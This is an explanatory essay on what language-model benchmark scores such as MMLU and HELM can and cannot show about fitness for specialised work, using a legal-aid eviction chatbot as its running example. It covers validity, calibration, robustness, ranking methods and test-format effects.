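# Broad evaluation of language models, and what benchmark scores can show about fitness for legal, policy and other specialised work

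## What does a benchmark score say, and what does a deployer need to know?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a court judgment or answer a question about rent arrears without a separate program for each task. This generality makes the models useful but also hard to test, because there is no single specification to check them against.

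Language models are usually evaluated with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to a hermit's house and is injured when a buried explosive charge goes off. The model has to determine whether he can recover damages. In the original procedure, the tester shows the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the tester takes the most likely letter as its answer. A script compares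 these answers with the key to calculate the model's accuracy, the share it got right. Random guessing would score 25%.

People rarely ask lawyers multiple-choice questions. When a question has a short free-text answer, a script can still check whether it matches a reference answer. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, works this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish the parts of a benchmark: the phenomenon of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for it (word problems) and the metric (exact match). Longer answers need a rubric, in which an expert lists what a good answer must contain. One such requirement, called a criterion, might be that the answer tells the tenant the deadline for replying to the court. A grader marks each criterion as met or not.

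The grader can be a human expert, but experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public bodies that work on AI testing, recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automating tends to lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may differ from what they set out to measure.

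However the answers are graded, the results are nearly always averaged, which can hide large differences between subjects. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but its scores by subject ranged from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy, and professional law was among its weak subjects. An average is also only an estimate, because the test items are a sample of all the questions that could have been asked. MMLU has at least 100 test questions per subject. For a model that gets 80 of 100 right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so its true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Even this range assumes that the test questions resemble a random sample of the questions the deployer cares about.

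Benchmarks have grown broader. Researchers used to test language software mostly on one dataset at a time, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets and ranked systems by their unweighted average over the tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for humans, and offered eight harder tasks in its place. It weighted the tasks equally because there was no fair criterion for weighting them differently, and it excluded tasks that required specialist knowledge, so the average had no direct bearing on any profession. Both suites were labelled "general-purpose", and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that this framing presents success on a particular handful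 of tasks as progress towards language understanding as a whole. MMLU added professional subjects, including law and medicine. By mid-2024 leading models scored about 88% on it, close to the 89.8% its creators had estimated for experts. BIG-bench, a large community collection of reasoning and other tasks from 2022, was broader still. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) put the best accuracy on BIG-bench's 23-task hard subset above 90% and replaced all 23 tasks. Also in 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, which tests many models on many uses with several metrics besides accuracy.

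### A legal-aid office and its tenants

Suppose a legal-aid office is deciding whether to let a language model answer tenants' questions about eviction notices. A tenant might write that her landlord has taped a paper to the door giving her three days to leave, and ask whether he can do that. The office has a few housing lawyers and far more tenants than they can call back. A vendor offers a model with an excellent score on a well-known general benchmark.

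Offices have already faced this choice. In 2024, Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) launched LIA, a chatbot that gave legal information on eviction, child custody, domestic violence and other civil matters. It handled more than 50,000 conversations in its first year, and the organisation has since replaced it with a second version.

The vendor's score measures the model's average performance on the tested items, with the tester's prompts and in the version the tester used. A model that fails elementary questions about contracts and courts is a poor candidate for housing law, so the office can use the score to rule it out without further work. But the score doesn't cover most of what the office needs to know.

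Local law is the most obvious gap. Eviction rules differ from state to state, and small procedural points decide cases. According to MassLandlords' *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, an AI-written notice that arrives mid-month and gives the renter 30 days to leave has a high chance of failing in court. A general law score shows almost nothing about whether a model gets such points right.

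Some benchmarks are more specific. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built Housing Statute QA from a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers had compiled. Its main set has 6,853 yes-or-no questions across more than 50 US jurisdictions. These questions are much closer to the office's work, but if they were spread evenly, each jurisdiction would have only about 130. A model could also have a good national average and still do badly in the office's own state.

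The questions in that set are also short and complete. They average 15 tokens (words or parts of words), and each concerns the law of a known state. In Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), Keith Porcaro, a law professor who audited the North Carolina chatbot with his students, describes the stories that real clients bring as messy, emotional and incomplete. The tenant with the paper on her door has left out the reason for the notice, the date it arrived and whether she has a lease. The best reply is probably a question, but a chatbot gets no credit for asking one when the answer key contains only "yes" and "no".

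Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious errors are. It counts misstating a filing fee by a few dollars the same as telling a tenant she can ignore a court summons. In *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026) examined a chatbot that Nevada's courts provide for people handling family-law or probate cases. They rated its answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale, from wrong or misleading answers that could hurt a user who followed them to correct answers with a next step the user could take. According to Duke Law, about 46% earned the top grade and 1% the bottom. That 1% is roughly fifteen sessions, if each session counts once. Whether fifteen is tolerable depends on what would have happened to those people, which the percentage doesn't show. Porcaro doubts that anyone has yet found the right balance of benefit and harm.

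A reader can misunderstand a correct answer. A tenant may read "you may have a defence" as "you don't need to go to the hearing". Porcaro argues that designers should plan for this, so that users are not solely responsible for catching a mistake before someone loses their rights. A test that compares a model's answers with an answer key does not measure whether readers understand them.

The office also has to plan for changes after launch. NAAIMES cautions that a provider can change how it serves a model, for example by altering its configuration, and that the effect on behaviour may be hard to detect from aggregate results. The law also changes, while the knowledge a model absorbed in training does not, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Many legal tools therefore have the model consult a store of current documents. Legal Aid of North Carolina's *LIA Overview* (2025) assigns staff in each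 practice area to keep LIA's information accurate, and the organisation added material on disaster relief within days of Hurricane Helene in 2024. Tenants who use such a tool depend on its documents, its instructions and the people who maintain them as well as on the model, but the vendor's benchmark score covers only the model.

### Terms for the gap

Some of the vocabulary for this problem comes from psychologists, who faced a version of it long before language models existed. An ability such as legal reasoning is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For instance, a model that has memorised old bar-exam questions will do well on them without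 showing much legal reasoning. Because of this risk, Zheng and colleagues kept one set of practice bar questions private and reported its results separately.

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on another task. MMLU's law questions would have predictive validity for the office if models with higher scores also made fewer mistakes in replies to its tenants. Reliability is how consistent a score stays when irrelevant details of the test change. If shuffling the four answer options lowers a model's score from 84% to 78%, a three-point lead over another model is weak evidence that it is better.

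Unlike these properties, which belong to tests and to what people infer from them, fitness for purpose belongs to the system. It means performing well enough for a stated job, with stated users and safeguards. A model might be fit to explain the words on an eviction notice if a lawyer reviews a sample of replies every week, but unfit to tell a tenant whether the notice is valid. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is fit for its purpose, based on evidence others can inspect. The office's board would have assurance if members could read the test questions, the lawyers' grades and the record of failures, but not if they had only the vendor's word. Engineers use the term "assurance case" for the written argument that links such evidence to the claim that the system is fit.

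Calling a benchmark "valid" is incomplete without saying what it is valid for. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to state their claim and decide whether it concerns a criterion, roughly an observable outcome, or a construct. "The model chose the right letter on 90% of these questions" needs little support beyond the test record. "The model understands law" needs much more, and "the model will serve our tenants safely" needs evidence about tenants.

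### Comparing models and justifying a deployment

Some people use benchmark scores to find out which model is better, and others to justify deploying a particular model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the uses of benchmarks, and the same published score often has to serve both purposes.

Comparing models depends only on their relative scores. A few wrong entries in the answer key will often lower every model's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking intact. But a comparison does need items hard enough to separate the candidates, and benchmarks run out of these. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues test for saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a test of that size. They found saturation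 in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

For a deployer, how well a model performs matters more than how it ranks against other models. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 beat its smaller versions on MMLU by almost 20 points, but its accuracy on law was near random, so it was unfit to give legal advice. Saturation can even be good news for a deployer because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, a valid benchmark that has become saturated marks a task that models can do. If five models explained eviction notices equally well, the office would be content with any of them, provided the explanations were good enough.

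The two aims also call for different test procedures. NAAIMES recommends keeping scoring rules constant whenever evaluators compare outputs, but it lets the prompts and settings depend on the purpose, and it recommends conditions close to real use where practical. A fair comparison between models may require identical short prompts. The office would rather give each candidate the instructions, documents and warnings it would have on the website, and test it on messages that tenants actually sent.

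The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance on both benchmark testing and custom assessment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmark testing as a common tool that can inform procurement and is particularly useful when time or expertise is short, but that cannot meet every objective. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. Legal-aid groups have begun to build their own tests of this kind. A class at Stanford Law School worked on prototypes for tasks such as spotting defects in a three-day eviction notice, and its planned outputs included standards for judging whether a system is safe and accurate enough to pilot.

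A leaderboard compares a model with other models, but a deployer also needs to know how it compares with a leaflet, a telephone queue or a search engine. Porcaro argues that courts and legal organisations should judge a chatbot against whatever else they could offer. An error rate that looks poor beside the best model on the market might still be an improvement for a tenant who would otherwise have had no answer before her three days ran out. The chatbot might also be worse than the leaflet, and finding out requires testing both.

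## How does evaluation across many scenarios work?

Before Stanford researchers released HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), developers chose their own benchmarks and ran them in their own ways. In the paper of the same name, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compiled the published results and found that the average model had scores on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common, so readers could not use them to tell which model was better.

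"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) is based on three principles. Evaluators should cover a broad range of uses and state which ones they leave out. They should measure several qualities for each use, since an accurate model may still be slow, overconfident or worse for some groups of people. They should also test all models under the same conditions, so that differences in scores come from the models and not from how they were tested.

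Earlier suites such as BIG-bench were collections of datasets and covered only what those datasets happened to contain. To make its gaps visible, HELM starts with a list of what people might want from a language model and then matches available datasets to it. Readers can compare the list with the tests to see what is missing.

### From uses to tests

HELM defines a scenario by a task, a domain and a language. The task is what the model has to do, such as answering questions or summarising. The domain is the kind of text, including who wrote it and when. One of the paper's examples is answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write today, in English. The legal-aid office's scenario would be answering questions in messages that tenants write now, in English and perhaps Spanish. Bar-exam questions have the same task but a different domain, because examiners wrote them for law graduates.

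Nobody can test every combination, so Liang and colleagues took a list of tasks from the programme of a large 2022 conference on language processing and kept the six that ordinary users encounter directly. They represented these tasks with 16 core scenarios.

| Task | Core scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Answer a question about a book or film script (NarrativeQA) |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Rank web passages by how well they answer a search query (MS MARCO) |
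| Summarisation | 2 | Condense a news article (CNN/DailyMail) |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Label a film review positive or negative (IMDB) |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Decide whether a comment on a news site is toxic (CivilComments) |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1 | Sort texts for 11 practical purposes, such as spotting unfair terms of service (RAFT) |

A conference programme reflects what researchers study, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that companies were already offering models for uses outside the programme. The core scenarios include neither conversation nor advice. The team also covered tasks and domains separately, which they warn can hide problems in particular combinations, such as toxicity detection on text by marginalised groups. Similarly, a suite can include question answering and legal text without including any questions about a legal text.

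HELM's other 26 scenarios, called targeted, isolate particular skills and risks: command of English, knowledge, reasoning, reproduction of copyrighted text, disinformation, social bias and toxic output. Of all 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream evaluation.

### A single run

A scenario is a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. To get a score, the tester also needs an adaptation, which is a procedure for getting a general model to answer test items. HELM's adaptation is a prompt with five worked examples, much like MMLU's, and HELM extends the method to summaries, reviews and search results.

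A script went through up to 1,000 items per scenario, with the same five examples each time. The team then ran the whole test twice more with other examples to see how much the choice of examples affected the score.

Most language models in 2022 were trained to continue text and had little training in following instructions, so the examples in the prompt also showed them what form an answer should take. Without examples, some models scored 0% on some scenarios.

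Identical prompts matter because developers like to report their best results. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs HELM, gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra. The model scored 90.04% on MMLU with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with ordinary five-example prompts. A buyer who compared the higher figure with a rival's five-example score would credit Gemini Ultra with about six points that came from the prompting method.

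Standard conditions do not suit every model equally. One of the 30 models, T0++, was built to work without examples but was given five. The layout of the prompt alone could also change accuracy drastically, and the best layout differed between models. HELM's scores therefore compare models under one reasonable procedure. A deployer who tunes the prompt to one model may get better results from it, and the ranking might change.

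### Seven metrics

To decide what to measure, Liang and colleagues compiled about thirty qualities from the topics of AI conferences. They kept the seven that a tester can measure by sending text to a model and examining its output: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They excluded security and maintainability because these depend on the system around the model, and accountability, legality, oversight and user experience because these depend on the social setting. The exclusions are reasonable for a test of models, but they cover much of what the legal-aid office's board would ask about.

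How accuracy is measured depends on the scenario. For classification it is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, while for many questions with short free-text answers it is F1, which measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the reference.

Calibration concerns the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers by probability, divides them into groups and compares each group's average probability with its actual accuracy:

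ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, accₖ the share of that group that is correct, and confₖ the average probability the model gives to its answers in that group. HELM uses ten groups of equal size. A simpler hypothetical example has 100 yes-or-no questions about housing law and two groups. For the 50 answers the model is surest of, its average probability is 0.95 and 40 are right (0.80), a gap of 0.15. For the other 50, the average is 0.65 and 30 are right (0.60), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

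An office could use such probabilities to pass doubtful questions to a lawyer. HELM has a separate measure for this, selective classification, which includes the model's accuracy on the 10% of items where its probability is highest. A model with a poor ECE can still do well on this measure if its right answers tend to get higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

Robustness is about small changes to the input. The tester makes several versions of each item, for instance with misspellings or different capitalisation, and counts only the model's worst result:

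robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ s(f(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is an item, Tⱼ one of the changes, f the model, yᵢ the reference answer and s the score for a single answer. A model that answers a question correctly in five versions and wrongly in a sixth gets 0 for that question. Robust accuracy is therefore a stricter measure than average accuracy on misspelled text.

For two scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB, HELM also includes edits to the input that should change the correct answer. In a housing-law test, such an edit might change a three-day notice to a thirty-day one. These edits are harder to produce because someone has to work out the new correct answer for each one, and HELM used them only where a dataset's creators had already done that work.

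HELM's main fairness measure uses the same worst-case approach but changes the test items in other ways. It rewrites them from standard American English into African American English, or swaps terms that indicate race or gender. To measure bias, HELM checks how unevenly a model's output mentions different groups or links them to occupations. To measure toxicity, it runs the output through Perspective API, an automatic detector of abusive language. Efficiency covers running time and, where developers disclosed enough information, the energy used in training.

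Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity scores for four multiple-choice scenarios, which have none because they involve no free text. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness scores for the two summarisation scenarios. One reason was that the team doubted the reference summary would still be right for an altered article.

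### The 2022 results

The study tested 30 models from 12 organisations in 4,939 runs, during which the models processed about 12 billion tokens. The commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and the openly available ones took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. Coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented full coverage. Google's PaLM and some other leading models were missing because the team had no access to them.

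These models are all long out of date, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but some of the results still show what an average score can hide.

TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% with misspellings and similar small changes. Under the worst-case rule, this means that for a large share of the questions, at least one harmless change made the answer much worse. It doesn't mean that a typical typo halved the quality of the answers. Accuracy and robustness rose and fell together across the core scenarios, so the overall results gave no reason to expect such a drop. The drop could still matter more than the overall pattern to an office whose tenants type on their phones.

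OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. In one RAFT task, models decide which research papers should pass the first screening for a systematic review about charitable giving. On that task, text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, while several models with worse overall results reached 97.5%.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. RAFT's organisers keep the labels of their full test set private, so Liang and colleagues tested on part of the public examples. Their figures are consistent with a test of only 40 items, since 39 out of 40 is 97.5% and 49 out of 120, the total for three runs, is 40.8%. Several models may have scored exactly 97.5% because nearly all the papers belonged to one class and the models gave that answer every time. The result is good evidence that an overall leader can fail at a particular job, but weaker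 evidence that the other models could do it.

More accurate models sometimes did worse on other metrics. BBQ, one of the targeted scenarios, consists of questions about people from different social groups, and some of the texts don't contain enough information to answer them. text-davinci-002 was by far the most accurate model on BBQ, with 89.5% against 48.4% for the runner-up. Yet the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to the ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. Calibration had no consistent relation to accuracy. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

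Similar averages could also hide unequal treatment. Meta's OPT judged the toxicity of comments with 51.3% accuracy when they mentioned Black people and 50.8% when they mentioned White people, but its robust accuracy was 8.8% on the first set of comments and 24.3% on the second. Low figures are unsurprising for a model close to guessing, since three independent guesses on a yes-or-no question are all right only one time in eight, but guessing does not explain why one figure was almost three times the other.

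### Turning many scores into one ranking

A table with thousands of cells is hard to use, and most readers want to know which model came first. A plain average of scores is difficult to interpret when one scenario is scored by exact match and another by word overlap. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a later and smaller version of HELM, therefore ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average of these shares over all scenarios.

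The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the number depends on which models are compared. The scores below are invented to show how much the choice of models can change it.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 77 | 72 | 64 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 63 | – | 0.44 |
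| D | 68 | 63 | 62 | – | 0.11 |

With only A and B in the table, A wins two of the three scenarios, so its mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Then the evaluator adds C and D, which rank below both A and B on the first two scenarios and between B and A on the third. A now beats all three other models on two scenarios and none on the third, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. B beats two of the three others on the first two scenarios and all of them on the third, so its mean win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.78, which puts it ahead of A even though neither model's scores changed.

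The reversal happens because a mean win rate depends only on how models rank in each scenario and ignores the size of the gaps between them. On the third scenario, adding C and D moves A from second place to last, although A is still only four points behind B. A plain average of the three scores would put A slightly ahead, at 71.7 against 71.0, whether or not C and D are included. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that score between its own model and a rival on scenarios where its own model is ahead.

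The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. Nine of HELM's 16 core scenarios are question answering, so an average over scenarios gives that task 56% of the weight and sentiment analysis about 6%. These weights depend on how many datasets the designers chose for each task, and would match a deployer's needs only by coincidence.

### What HELM left out

The 2022 selection contained no clinical data, although the paper uses clinical notes to illustrate a scenario. It also contained no financial data, unless bank customers' queries in RAFT count. Two of RAFT's 11 tasks use legal text. In one, the model decides whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision, and in the other it identifies unfair terms of service. The targeted scenarios include logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, such as working out who sits at which table, but these require no legal knowledge.

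LegalSupport, which the HELM team created, is the one scenario built to test legal reasoning. The model receives an argument and the legal conclusions of two court cases, and has to choose the case that supports the argument more persuasively. The arguments and correct answers come from real judicial opinions. Lawyers do weigh precedents, but this format probably doesn't represent that work well. Lawyers usually have to find the cases first, among thousands. They then read the full decisions, check that no later court has overruled them, and work out whether the court's rulings bind the judge hearing their case. In LegalSupport, these steps are already done and the model only has to choose between two options, so guessing scores 50%. A high score would show that a model can compare two short legal statements, but would be little evidence that it could research a tenant's defence.

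HELM also has no universal formula for combining its seven metrics. The 2022 study reports a separate win rate for each, and a model could rank high on accuracy and low on bias. Liang and colleagues think the relative importance of the metrics depends on values and circumstances. Speed, for example, may matter more in a mobile app. A single formula would have applied the same weights to everyone.

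"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" advises practitioners to start by picking the scenarios relevant to their use. For the legal-aid office in 2022, those might have been LegalSupport, the two legal tasks in RAFT, and the questions that come with a passage containing the answer, which resemble a chatbot working from the office's own documents. Robustness would be especially important because tenants make typing errors, and so would calibration if doubtful questions were to go to a lawyer. The overall ranking would matter little because it includes tasks such as film reviews and news summaries. It would also have been useful for the office to learn that none of the scenarios resembled a frightened person's account of an eviction.

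### Later versions

The original study, now called HELM Classic, was expensive to repeat, and the models soon changed in ways that made repeating parts of it impossible. CRFM later published smaller leaderboards for particular purposes.

| Version | Legal content | How it ranks models |
|---|---|---|
| Classic (2022) | LegalSupport and two RAFT tasks | Win rate, separately for each metric |
| Lite (2023) | 5 of the 162 tasks in LegalBench | Mean win rate |
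| Safety (2024) | None | Mean score |
| Capabilities (2025) | Law questions within MMLU-Pro | Mean score |

HELM Lite has ten scenarios and measures only capabilities. It added medical licensing questions, translation and LegalBench, a large collection of legal interpretation tasks. To save money, it uses only five LegalBench tasks, about 3% of the collection, all with multiple-choice answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) classifies only LegalBench, of the ten scenarios, under law. Law therefore has a larger share of the scenarios than before, at a tenth, but five tasks are a small sample of what lawyers do.

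Liang and colleagues dropped many of the original metrics from Lite. They left out calibration because many newer models no longer provided their probabilities, and the misspelled and rewritten items because robustness and fairness had correlated so well with accuracy in the 2022 data. That is a sound reason if the aim is to rank models, since the extra scores would seldom change the order. But a deployer still has good reason to run the test, because a model's score can fall on the altered items, as TNLG v2's did on NarrativeQA.

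Lite also scores format strictly, so a chatty reply could lose points even if it contained the right answer. GPT-4 came first overall, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse partly because it followed the format instructions less well. The team argues that format matters when another program has to read the output, though a human reader would not mind. The legal-aid office has human readers, so some of the replies that lost points would not be errors for its purposes. The best model also varied by scenario. GPT-4 led on LegalBench, but smaller models led on reading stories and answering search queries.

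*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a separate leaderboard for safety that tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. These general categories of harm do not include confidently misstating a filing deadline, which may be the most dangerous error a chatbot can make when advising a tenant.

HELM Capabilities replaced Lite's older tests with five harder ones, for general knowledge, scientific reasoning, mathematics, dialogue and following instructions. Law appears only as one subject within the general-knowledge test, MMLU-Pro. The leaderboard uses the mean score, which has the advantage of staying the same when other models are added.

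Tests on which scores vary widely affect a ranking by mean score more than tests on which they vary little. HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from Stanford CRFM (2025), tests how models handle very long documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first with a mean of 0.588 across five scores, which ranged from 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about a novel to 0.174 on summarising one. All the models scored between 0.11 and 0.176 on summaries, because the word-overlap measure used for them rarely gives high values. On one of the question-answering tests, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, so the difference between the best and worst models on that test moves the mean almost five times as much as the difference on summaries. A law firm that wanted summaries of long contracts would learn little from the mean.

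The other leaderboard, HELM Arabic, combines seven benchmarks in the same way. Arabic.AI, the company whose model came first, helped to produce it. Outsiders can check the result using the published prompts and answers, which is more than most vendors offer, but a buyer should know about the connection. The evaluators switched off the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and excluded models that cannot work without it. This kept conditions equal, but it left out some models and tested others in a mode that a deployer might not use.

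CRFM also looked for ways to cut the cost of large suites. In 2025 it added adaptive testing, which relies on the Rasch model from educational testing. The Rasch model assigns each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale, and predicts:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The team estimated these values from the results of 183 models on more than 78,000 questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from held-out data, the method assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 83% of the time. Once the difficulties are known, a program can test a new model with far fewer questions by picking the most informative ones, typically those the model has an even chance of getting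 right. This relies on the assumption that a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones. Deployers still have reason to test the easy ones, because an unexpected failure on a common question will affect many people.

Besides these general suites, the project documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, mentions leaderboards for medicine, finance and regulatory compliance. The medical one, MedHELM, grew into a substantial separate study. These additions filled some of the gaps identified in the 2022 paper.

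### After June 2026

HELM was meant to be a living benchmark, with new models and scenarios added continually, but it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software as best they can, and the code and leaderboards remain public. The volunteers still accept some contributions to the code, including well-known models and scenarios, but the official leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Models released since then have no official HELM score, so any official score a vendor quotes is for an older model.

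The software is still useful to an organisation that wants to run its own tests. It keeps scenarios, prompts and metrics separate, so the legal-aid office could write a scenario from its tenants' questions and apply the existing metrics to it. But many parts depend on outside services that may change or close, and CRFM recommends checking that a scenario and a model still work before relying on them.

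No single project has taken over everything HELM did. Evaluators can run tests with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program with a large library of benchmarks, or with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute created. Both tools leave the choice of tests to the user. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask their own questions, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The questions are more varied than those in a fixed benchmark, but a voter may prefer a fluent answer about eviction law without knowing that it is wrong.

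Many readers now get a general ranking from capability indices, such as Epoch AI's, which combine results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. A public body that takes six months to buy a system may well end up with a model that no longer leads.

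## When does a score fail to measure what it claims to measure?

Rankings and capability indices combine benchmark scores, so faults in the scores also affect the rankings and indices. A test may not measure the ability it is named for. Other faults come from how the tester runs the test, the model's training data or the grading. A buyer can check for many of these faults before relying on a vendor's figure.

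### Tests that measure something else

People often cite GSM8K scores as evidence of general reasoning, but solving its school mathematics problems also requires understanding the text and doing the arithmetic. A model that finds the right steps but multiplies incorrectly gets no credit. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which a program then calculates. The choice of questions can also distort a score. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Good AIME results don't show that a model can cope with larger numbers.

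To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these for relevance and kept 522. A team of 29 experts then checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded. A second reviewer sorted the expert's answers into standard categories.

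Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but about half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Of the papers, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever data is easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

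These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Such moderate disagreement is very unlikely to have reduced a majority to 16%. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, which vendors often quote.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. The right-hand column below applies it to a hypothetical test of housing law.

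| Recommendation | In a housing-law test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether "eviction law" covers court procedure, tenants' defences or both |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Don't mark a correct answer wrong because of its layout |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from questions tenants ask, not from the nearest exam |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what old bar-exam questions leave out |
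| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions private |
| Compare models statistically | Report the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the law or from, say, long messages |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the score should bear on advice to tenants |

### The same question in another format

Even a well-chosen question can produce different results when the tester presents it differently. HELM includes HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when they presented each ending separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. When they listed the same four endings together, as in an exam, and the model had to name a letter, it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. OPT had not been trained to follow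 instructions, and it apparently could not match the ending it rated most likely to the right letter. The lower score therefore reflects OPT's difficulty with the multiple-choice format more than its common sense.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found score differences of up to 76 points for one version of Meta's Llama 2 after small changes in formatting. For GPT-3.5 the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. Even six points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

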